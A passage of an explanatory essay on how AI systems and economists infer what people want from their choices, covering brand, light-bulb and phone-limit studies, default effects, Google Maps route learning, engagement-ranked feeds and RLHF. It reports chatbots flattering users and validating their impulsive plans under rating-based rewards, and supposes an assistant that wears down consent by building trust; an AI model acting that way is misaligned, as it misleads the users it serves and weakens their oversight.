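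Researchers have tried to fix this by giving the language model a smaller role. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model suggests what a person might believe or want and estimates how likely they would be to act as they did in each case. A separate calculation combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the system considers more mental states or looks further back in time. Zhang and colleagues report the best results yet on several benchmarks of reasoning about other minds.

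Their approach assumes that people act rationally given their goals and beliefs. It can easily represent a smoker who wrongly believes that the damage is already done. It does not represent lapses of will separately, so it can allow for one only if the language model's estimates happen to reflect it. The system also favors explanations that give a more certain answer. Certainty is unreliable here, because the noisy-rationality formula gave the wrong answer with more certainty after each day of smoking.

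Current language models reason much better than the ones in these tests, but better reasoning may not solve the problem. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning moved the models' predictions closer to the expected-value rule. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models which reason before answering still maximize expected gains by default when making their own choices. Choosing for oneself is different from judging someone else, but GPT-4o followed the expected-value rule closely in both cases, with a correlation of 0.90 when it played a participant and 0.94 when it predicted a participant's choices. A newer model with the same tendency, given only the smoker's purchases, would probably conclude that the smoker wants to smoke.

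## How economists separate mistakes from preferences

Governments tax cigarettes, subsidize efficient light bulbs and enrol workers in pension plans, partly because they think people would otherwise choose badly. Economists who evaluate these policies have to say which choices were mistakes. They study real shoppers, whose true rewards nobody knows, and behaviour alone is consistent with any goal, so they have to add an assumption. This is usually a rule about which people's choices, or which of a person's own choices, show what people want.

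### What pharmacists buy

In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own brand for $1.99. Both had the same dose of the same active ingredient. People who paid the extra $4.30 may have got something for it, such as more reliable manufacturing or the comfort of a familiar name, or they may have wrongly believed that Bayer worked better. Sales figures can't separate these explanations, because what a shopper buys depends on what she thinks the brand is worth, whether or not she is right.

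Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, therefore looked at shoppers who know a lot about the product. They had records of 77 million shopping trips by about 125,000 American households, who scanned the barcodes of what they bought. They also asked the shoppers for their occupations and the active ingredients of five headache remedies. Pharmacists got 89 per cent of the ingredients right, compared with 59 per cent for the average respondent. National brands made up 26 per cent of the average household's headache remedies and 9 per cent of the pharmacists'.

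To interpret this gap as a mistake, Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that a brand's true benefit is the same for informed and uninformed shoppers, so everyone would be better off valuing brands as an expert does. Suppose Bayer costs $4.30 more than the store brand. A shopper who thinks it is worth $5 more buys it, but if an expert would say it is worth only $1 more, she loses $3.30. They estimate that if everyone were as well informed as a pharmacist or doctor, and prices stayed the same, consumers would gain the equivalent of 4 per cent of spending on headache remedies.

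Neither income nor a general liking for bargains explains why experts buy more store brands, which eases the worry that they just have different tastes or are thriftier. Richer households generally buy fewer store brands, and doctors and pharmacists buy far more of them than other people on similar incomes. People who can name the ingredients of painkillers are no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt and sugar, but chefs choose store brands for 77 per cent of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60 per cent for the average household.

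The assumption is less convincing where taste matters. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2 per cent on average, and for 93 of them chefs were more likely to buy it. If chefs prefer a particular mustard, they may be tasting something most people can't, and people who copied them would then be paying for a difference they couldn't taste.

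Information can also change the benefit itself. Bronnenberg and colleagues point out that if believing in Bayer makes it relieve headaches better, the uninformed shopper gets a real benefit. If that extra relief is worth $5 to her, she gains 70 cents by buying Bayer, and a pharmacist who talked her out of it would leave her worse off.

It would be harder to use experts as a guide for the smoker, because an expert's choices are a good standard only for mistakes that expertise removes, and a doctor who smokes may be giving in to temptation like anyone else. Also, if doctors smoke less than other people, that could be because they know the risks or because people who care about their health are more likely to become doctors.

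### Light bulbs before and after the facts

Another way to tell mistakes from preferences is to give people the facts and see whether they change their minds. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this with light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs use a quarter of the electricity of incandescent ones and last about eight times as long, but in 2010 they filled only 28 per cent of the household sockets that could take them. Buyers might not have realized how much they could save, or they might have disliked fluorescent light.

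The experiment had 1,533 participants from a panel designed to represent the American population. Each had $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at 15 different relative prices. Most then learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, including bulbs and electricity. A control group read about lighting in general instead. Everyone then chose again at the same 15 prices. One of the choices was picked at random and carried out, and the participant received those bulbs and what was left of the $10.

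At equal prices, the information raised the share choosing the fluorescent bulb by 12 percentage points, to about 77 per cent. It raised the average premium people would pay for the fluorescent bulb over the incandescents by $2.30.

Allcott and Taubinsky treat the second set of choices as the standard. They assume that the information was a "pure nudge", meaning it told people what they didn't know, drew their full attention to energy costs and did nothing else. They call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. If it holds, the $2.30 measures the average mistake. They calculate that the best subsidy would be about $3 a bulb, based on the average mistake among people who are close to switching, because a subsidy matters most for them. They also find that mistakes about energy costs don't justify banning incandescents, because many people still wanted them after learning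 the facts, and some would pay a good deal more for them.

A pure nudge must not persuade people, but participants who had just read about the savings might have thought the researchers wanted them to buy fluorescent bulbs. To check this, Allcott and Taubinsky also warned some of them that the bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. These participants responded to the savings information about as strongly as the others. This is good evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, although it can't rule out subtler kinds of persuasion.

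The information may also have done too little. Even after receiving it, the average person would pay only about $5 more for a bulb that saves $40. Perhaps people dislike fluorescent light, or perhaps they still give too little weight to savings that arrive a few cents at a time. Allcott and Taubinsky acknowledge that their information might not correct such a bias. In a separate experiment at a large home improvement store, information had no statistically significant effect on what shoppers bought. Those shoppers may already have had more information, or may have taken in less of what the researchers told them. To infer what informed people would choose, an observer has to decide which experiment's participants count as informed.

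### Paying to be stopped

Information might help a smoker who thinks the damage is already done, but not one who knows the risks, plans to quit and smokes anyway. If the second smoker expects to give in, he might pay for something that stops him, and economists look for this kind of payment as a sign of a self-control problem.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied phone use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily limits for themselves. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and people who reached their limit usually couldn't override it immediately.

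The researchers offered no reward for setting limits, but 78 per cent of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants valued having the limits for three weeks at an average of $4.20, although someone who always stops when they mean to would have no reason to pay for them.

Another randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit. Habit makes lapses more harmful, because an extra half hour tonight also makes the apps harder to put down tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model with both habit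 and self-control problems, and estimated that without self-control problems people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, a reduction of 31 per cent. The estimate depends on the form of the model, including how it assumes habits fade.

Calling those 48 minutes a mistake assumes that the plan people make in advance is the right standard. Paying for a limit shows that someone expects to disagree with their later self, but not which self is right. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes why some people trust the earlier choice, which is made at a distance from temptation, while others trust the later one, because people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment and intellectualize too much beforehand. For example, someone who plans a quiet evening without her phone may be forgetting how much she enjoys talking to her friends. Bernheim and Rangel conclude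 that patterns of choice can't settle which choice is right.

Other evidence from the experiment only weakly favours the earlier self. People in both groups were less likely to report using their phones for longer than they intended. But this measure compares what they did with what they had planned, so it favours the earlier self only if we already assume the plan was right. The payments also improved an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people found it easier to concentrate. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

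Willingness to pay is also an imperfect sign of a conflict. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Carrera and colleagues showing that people sometimes accept commitment offers by mistake or to please the experimenter. They think this is less of a problem in their own study, because participants kept their limits for 12 weeks and those who used them more also reported more trouble with self-control. But the surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the researchers expect the limits would have had a smaller effect without that encouragement.

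People who don't pay to limit their own choices may also have a self-control problem. A naive smoker expects to quit on Monday without help, and a smoker who expects to struggle may still refuse a lock on the cigarette drawer because he might have a terrible week and want to smoke. Participants in the phone study, however, underestimated their future use by only about 4 per cent.

The experiment doesn't show that people want to give up social media. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same data, estimates that self-control problems cost $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. It also cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. The effect of self-control problems varied widely, adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22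 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. An assistant that cut everyone's use by the average amount would therefore cut too much or too little for most of them.

### Choices that survive a change of presentation

Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal avoids taking sides between the earlier and the later self. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices conflict, they leave the two options unranked. They prove that under weak assumptions these rankings are never circular, so economists can use them to compare policies. They also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling what the person chose.

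Suppose the smoker always buys the cheaper of two identical packs, but chooses to quit when asked a month ahead and to smoke when the day comes. An assistant that followed this rule would learn to find him the cheaper pack, but not whether he should be smoking, because his choices about that conflict.

The rule still needs an assumption about what counts as the same choice. If "a cigarette today, chosen today" and "a cigarette today, chosen last month" are different options, the smoker hasn't contradicted himself. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A car's colour would stay the same, so it is part of the option. The time of the person's choice would no longer apply, so they would treat it as a circumstance that can affect the choice without affecting how good the options are. The order of a list and which option is the default are also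 circumstances of this kind. Hunger isn't, because it changes what a meal is worth to the person.

Researchers can draw more conclusions if they exclude some choices, such as those people made while confused or manipulated. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want each exclusion rigorously justified. A researcher who excludes what the smoker chooses on the day, for example, is deciding that quitting is the goal.

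In practice, researchers rarely see the same person face the same choice presented in two ways. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to work without such data. They imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. If customers have to opt in, 40 per cent give permission, compared with 65 per cent if they have to opt out, when the other 35 per cent refuse.

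The informative customers are the ones who go against the default. Suppose that nobody rejects an option because it is the default, and that the two groups of customers are alike. Then the 40 per cent who opt in would also have given permission if that had been the default, and the 35 per cent who opt out would also have refused if refusal had been the default. Together they make up 75 per cent of customers. Of these customers, 40/75, or 53 per cent, want to share their data. The remaining 25 per cent go along with whatever the default is.

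Goldin and Reck applied this to a large American company that changed its pension plan in 1998. Under the old rule, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1 per cent did. Under the new rule, the company enrolled them automatically, and 85.9 per cent stayed in. So 49.1 per cent would enrol under either rule and 14.1 per cent under neither, and 77.7 per cent of these consistent employees prefer to be in the plan. The other 36.8 per cent follow the default, and what they want depends on what the researcher assumes about them:

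| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer enrolment (per cent) | Share of all employees who prefer enrolment (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | 49.1 to 85.9 |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | 70.9 | 75.0 |
| They differ from similar consistent employees only in having less at stake | 56.1 | 69.2 |

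The second row is doubtful, because groups with more consistent employees also had a stronger preference for the plan. But under every assumption that gives a single number, most employees want to be enrolled.

All of this relies on what Goldin and Reck call the consistency principle, that people who choose the same thing under every presentation want what they choose. The principle fails in one of their examples, where some employees may turn down the pension under both rules because they put too much weight on having money now. Changing the default doesn't affect that bias, so the method counts their refusal as a preference. The same error would occur with a smoker who buys a pack however the shop arranges its shelves. To reveal his conflict, economists would have to compare what he chooses in advance with what he chooses on the day, and he would then no longer count as consistent.

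### Is there a true preference underneath?

The table assumes that employees who follow the default have a preference about the pension. Goldin and Reck note that some would deny this and would infer only the preferences of the consistent employees. A choice that changes with the presentation may not reflect a stable preference.

The best-known evidence for this view is *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). The researchers showed business students several products, including a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then asked for the most each student would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball.

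The students' valuations were consistent with one another, even though an irrelevant number had influenced how high they were. This is a problem for revealed preference, because an economist who saw only one student's later choices could find them perfectly consistent and conclude that they revealed the keyboard's true value to that student. Later work suggests that the effect is less dependable than it first seemed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found only very weak anchoring. Even so, people plausibly make up some valuations on the spot, particularly for things they have never bought.

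Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make a more general objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. On this picture, correcting for the distortions reveals what the inner agent wants. They object that economists have assumed this agent without giving a psychological account of how it would work.

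In one example, a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. Even with complete information, unlimited attention, perfect reasoning and perfect self-control, he might still find that seeing the cake first makes him want cake. He could know exactly why this happens and be happy to go along with it, without getting any fact wrong or making any error in logic. So removing every limitation from a person doesn't guarantee consistent preferences.

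If this is right, the smoker may not have a "true" preference either. He may want to smoke in some moods and to quit in others, with no deeper preference to decide between them. More data wouldn't help an assistant find a single reward function for him, because he wouldn't have one.

### A smaller notion of a mistake

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues in 2016 that correcting people's preferences doesn't require assuming that they have an inner rational agent. A policymaker can discount a choice based on a false belief because such a choice is poor evidence of what is good for the person who made it.

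Bernheim and Rangel's approach needs even less, because it respects choices as choices and makes no claim about any goal behind them. Bernheim justifies this caution by arguing that inferring people's well-being from their choices and measuring it directly both face serious conceptual difficulties. Their rule can also handle the keyboard example. Suppose the same student would pay up to $16 for the keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. She would buy it for $10 and refuse it at $60 whichever number she saw, so her choices give clear guidance at those prices. Bernheim and Rangel accept that her choices give no clear guidance between $16 and $56.

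A mistake can then be as modest as a misunderstanding of the options. A shopper who thinks Bayer contains a stronger drug is wrong, and anyone can check this by reading the label, without knowing what she ultimately wants. The same goes for a buyer who doesn't know what a light bulb costs to run. The objection about the inner agent has little force in these cases, but much more against the estimate that 31 per cent of social media use comes from self-control problems, because people who scroll for longer than they planned needn't be wrong about any fact.

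Under the modest notion of a mistake, an assistant has firm grounds to tell the smoker that quitting would still improve his health. If he already knows this and smokes anyway, he is in conflict with himself but hasn't misunderstood anything, so the assistant has no grounds for siding with his wish to quit. Many people would find this too permissive for cigarettes. To justify siding with that wish, they have to add a judgement that plans count for more than impulses, at least where addiction is involved.

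### Agreed standards instead of preferences

Another response is to stop trying to align AI with people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that a single utility function can't represent values that have no common measure. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on those standards, which could be possible even if they want very different things.

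The law sometimes uses a standard that experts accept in place of individual tastes. Fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, have a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the people they serve. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) applies these duties to AI systems. One of its examples is the prudent investor rule, which requires trustees to follow established methods of managing a portfolio. This standard fits the purpose of a trust, and a trustee who follows it doesn't need to work out each beneficiary's attitude to risk from their behaviour.

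For the smoker, such standards could depend on the service. A grocery service might have a duty to deliver the cigarettes he orders and not to advertise more, while a health coach might have a duty to bring up quitting. Neither would need to know his true reward function, and if he disliked the rules, he could at least read them and object.

But standards don't remove the need to infer what people want. Even in Benthall and Shekman's procedure, designers must assess the best interests of the people the system serves, possibly with machine learning, and then be loyal to those interests. A standard that suits most people can also fail someone unusual. For example, a prudently balanced portfolio may do little for a dying beneficiary who wants to spend everything on one last voyage.

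Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, agrees that preferences are an inadequate target. He argues that even assuming people's values take the form of a utility function is a normative commitment. But he makes a similar objection to written principles. With an instruction to be helpful and harmless, someone still has to decide which comes first when the two conflict, as they do when the smoker asks for a carton.

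Spizzirri also argues that any fixed standard can go out of date as the system it governs changes people's lives. Suppose a standard requires an assistant to get its user's consent before taking important actions. After years of use, people might agree to things they would once have refused, because the assistant has learned that trusting users are easier to help and has built up their trust. The assistant would still get their consent, but that consent would no longer protect them as the standard's writers intended. He concludes that standards must stay open to revision, but whether anyone can build a system that works this way remains, for him, an empirical question.

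## What data from feeds and chatbots show

Companies already infer what millions of people want from their behaviour, usually without deciding which choices were mistakes. This works well for driving directions and less well for social media feeds, and it has visibly failed at least once with chatbots.

### Learning from where people drive

Google Maps gives every stretch of road a score and chooses the route with the lowest total. The scores used to come from predicted travel time, plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google's engineers instead learned the scores from trips, adjusting them until the lowest-scoring routes resembled the ones travellers took. Their largest model has 360 million adjustable numbers, and nearly all of them are scores for individual stretches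 of road.

The 16 to 24 per cent improvement that Rawat and Rust cite is the relative rise in the "route match rate", according to Barnes (2023) in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*. This rate is the share of trips on which the traveller took exactly the route that Maps would suggest. For driving, it rose from 42.8 per cent with the hand-tuned costs to 49.6 per cent with the learned ones. A measure that also gives credit for partly overlapping routes rose from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent, a relative gain of only 4 per cent.

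Both measures show agreement with what drivers did, which isn't quite the same as what they wanted. The trips come from people who had navigation switched on, so many were presumably following a route Maps had suggested. If a driver trusts a mediocre suggestion and follows it, her trip counts as evidence that she likes the route.

Learned rewards can also reflect something other than a preference. In Nottingham, Maps had marked a road as private because it had a gate, and was sending drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly used the road, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch. The reward fixed the directions by cancelling out the error in the map, and doesn't mean that drivers like the gate. If someone corrected the map and kept the reward, Maps could start favouring that road for no good reason. The engineers acknowledge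 that some of the learned rewards don't reflect travellers' true preferences, even after they filtered the trips for quality.

The choice of assumed planner made little difference. In nine test cities, the engineers compared three versions of noisy rationality, which differ in how they assume drivers take alternative routes into account. With the most detailed reward model, all three matched between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent of driving trips. With the simplest reward model, which has only 3,900 adjustable numbers, the share fell to about 45 per cent.

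Maps also has a big advantage over most systems that learn from behaviour, because travellers type in their destination. It only has to infer how they trade off time, distance and road conditions. If the smoker asks for directions to a kiosk at midnight, Maps can give him a good route without inferring whether he wants to be going.

### How a feed can hold people longer and serve them worse

Most social media feeds use engagement to estimate what their users came for. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would stay on it for at least two minutes.

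Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

Their model divides a user into a reflective part and an impulsive part. The reflective part decides whether to open the app. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. The impulsive part responds only to the item on the screen. With probability p it moves straight on to the next one, and the reflective part can close the app only when this doesn't happen.

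The reflective part's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these is worth v − W once the time is paid for. After that, the impulsive part keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. So:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average benefit is negative, the reflective part foresees this and doesn't open the app. Here is what happens when each item is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1:

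| Content | p | q | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the reflective part's interest longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| Slightly hard to put down | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Very hard to put down | 10/11 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length records 20 items in both the second row and the fifth, but the user gains 20 in one case and nothing in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can vary, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. If the platform pushes p any further, the user quits, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses without warning.

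In this model, the platform tries to help its users, and its only mistake is assuming that longer sessions mean happier users.

Engagement can be a misleading measure even when users have no impulsive part. Suppose the platform replaces short instructional videos with long series that are slow to get to the point. With p = 0, q = 0.95 and v = 1.2, people watch 20 items and gain 4, whereas before the change they watched 10 and gained 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it is either harder to put down, or it holds people's interest longer but gives them less per item.

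Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective part's values as the user's real ones. They make this normative assumption openly, and it is the same one behind siding with the smoker's plan to quit. They also assume that users correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit. A naive user, who doesn't expect to get stuck, would keep opening the app after the benefit had turned negative, so the platform's data would not show a collapse in usage.

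Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out whether engagement is a good guide, though platforms get far too few answers to rank every item by them. In their model, if p is greater than q, the average benefit of a session falls with its length once sessions are long enough, and if q is greater than p, it rises. A platform could therefore ask people how they felt about a session and compare their answers with its length. It could also ask how much time they had wanted to spend, since any time beyond that indicates how strongly the impulsive part is in control.

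But minimizing this excess would be a poor goal. It is zero for people who never open the app, and some content is both harder to put down and more enjoyable on reflection. If each item's value rises with p, moderate temptation can leave the user better off.

### What it costs users to steer

Users can also try to teach a feed what they want by ignoring tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead they would need to plan for this to be worthwhile. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. The person's reflective side decides whether to play what the app suggests, and their impulsive side decides how long to listen. Because the singer holds the person's attention longer, an app that maximizes engagement will tend to suggest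 the singer.

Refusing the singer tells the app something, but the listener gives up whatever enjoyment the singer would have provided. Shirali considers a case in which so many other people like the tempting option that the app suggests it by default. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the listener looks ahead by more than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

suggestions, where r is the reward from playing each kind of music. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer is worth 8, the listener has to look more than 5 suggestions ahead. If the singer is worth 9, the number is 10. Listeners who don't look that far ahead will accept every suggestion of the singer, and the app will keep making them. Steering is hardest when the two options are close in value, though in that case the listener also loses less by giving in.

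A small button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even though pressing it takes some effort. If pressing it lowers the listener's reward by 1, and the singer holds the listener's attention twice as long as calm music does, the listener needs to look only 3.5 suggestions ahead when the rewards are 10 and 8. The app can learn what the listener wants from the press, so the listener no longer has to turn down every distracting song.

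These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that listeners know exactly how rewarding each option is, and that the app knows how each type of listener behaves and chooses its responses to maximize engagement. The result also suggests that steering is least helpful to the people who most need it, because those who give little weight to the future are the least likely to find it worthwhile.

### What Twitter users say they want

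Models like these show that engagement can mislead, but not how often it does. Milli and colleagues measured this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

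Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but people might simply have chosen to follow emotional accounts. The chronological set helps to control for this, because it shows what people would see based only on whom they follow. These are the differences between the two sets, in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning more in the engagement ranking:

| Outcome | Difference |
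|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Tweet expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy, all tweets | +0.12 |

Overall, users preferred the engagement ranking only very slightly, even though Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with this ranking. For political tweets, the ranking selected ones that users said they wanted less. It also made readers feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

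This fits the idea that angry political tweets work like potato chips, but there are other explanations. People might enjoy a political fight and not like to admit it in a survey, in which case the engagement data would reflect their preferences better than their answers do. Or they might think the tweets are important but unpleasant. Saying no in a survey also requires no sacrifice, whereas Allcott and colleagues' phone users were willing to give up money for the limits they wanted.

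Stated preferences have biases too. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets the user had rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking, and there were fewer tweets from people on that side. If an assistant treated these ratings as the user's goals, it would learn that many people want less hostility mainly when their own side is the target.

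The pool of about twenty tweets may have contained few civil tweets from the other side, so this could partly reflect what was available. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. Twitter's ranking affects which accounts people discover and follow, so it also influences the chronological set, and the comparison could understate the ranking's long-run effects.

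### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

Chatbots learn partly from ratings, which are a more deliberate signal than lingering on a tweet. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers and a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. They fit the reward model as if raters were noisily rational, so if raters consistently prefer answers that agree with them, agreement raises an answer's score as though it made the answer better.

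In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published by OpenAI, explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

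Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Because the update changed several things at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The trial is clearer evidence of the problem, because it measured whether users liked the model and found that they did.

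OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* (2025) reported in February that the company wanted its models to act as a firm sounding board for users' ideas instead of handing out praise. Two months later, the training signal had encouraged flattery instead.

Experiments since then have tested whether people prefer flattery even when it is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

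The chatbot had heard only one side of the conflict, so its agreement gave people little reason to become more certain. Becoming more certain wasn't necessarily a mistake, though, since some of them may have been in the right. The experiments also measured what people intended to do just after the conversation, not what they did later.

*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025), found a similar pattern for political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and held more extreme and more certain views after using them. They also judged these chatbots unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them highly biased, so asking users to rate a chatbot's fairness wouldn't have exposed the problem.

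The experiments also showed that people enjoyed talking to a flattering chatbot because it validated them, but their views became more extreme because it gave them one-sided facts. This suggests that a developer could keep some of the warmth people like and still present both sides.

Real conversations show some of the same tension. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's story of being persecuted. In others, it wrote an entire personal message that the user seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but conversations with more potential for distortion got higher approval ratings.

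Approval ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that the person had acted on the chatbot's judgement or advice, which suggests that some people regretted what they had done. But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to rate their conversations favourably. So waiting for a later rating may reveal some mistakes, but not false beliefs the person still holds.

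These findings are correlations, and people rate only some of their conversations. Someone in distress may be grateful for any sympathetic reply, whether or not it is a good one. Even so, a developer who trained on these ratings without correcting them would reward some of the conversations that most worried the researchers.

### Giving less weight to biased ratings

One possible correction is to keep the noisy-rationality formula but assume that raters are less reliable when a bias is likely. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed a way to do this in May 2026. They ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a rater's preference reflects a cognitive bias, and then give that one rating its own value of β, the formula's measure of reliability:

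β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the threshold at which the method starts to treat a rating as unreliable, and k sets how sharply β falls as the chance of bias rises. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a rating with a 10 per cent chance of being biased gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90 per cent chance gets 0.02.

Horter and colleagues use a famous puzzle to illustrate the kind of bias they mean. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

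Suppose three out of four raters prefer the wrong answer to this puzzle. With β fixed at 1, the reward model scores the wrong answer 1.1 higher than the right one, because the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.1. As with the smoker, no other fixed β can reverse this ranking. But if the three biased ratings have a β of about 0.02 and the sound one has a β of 0.98, the sound rating outweighs the other three, and the reward model scores the right answer about 3.6 higher.

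The method identifies which ratings to trust, so it works only if some of them are sound. The smoker who smokes on all thirty days of the month provides no sound ratings. Lowering β on all of those days would weaken the evidence that he prefers smoking, but it would not provide evidence that he prefers to quit.

Horter and colleagues tested the method mainly on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They gave each question a sound answer and a biased one, and generated artificial ratings that usually favoured the biased answer. They then trained a small language model on these ratings and measured how often it gave the sound answer. Without this training, it did so 42.4 per cent of the time.

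| Biased ratings for each sound one | Sound answers with β fixed at 1 (per cent) | Sound answers with adjusted β (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

These improvements are large, and results on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed. Other fixed values of β did about as badly as 1, as did random values, so the benefit came from lowering β for the right ratings. With a second small model, the method raised the share of sound answers from 45.8 per cent before training to 60.0 per cent.

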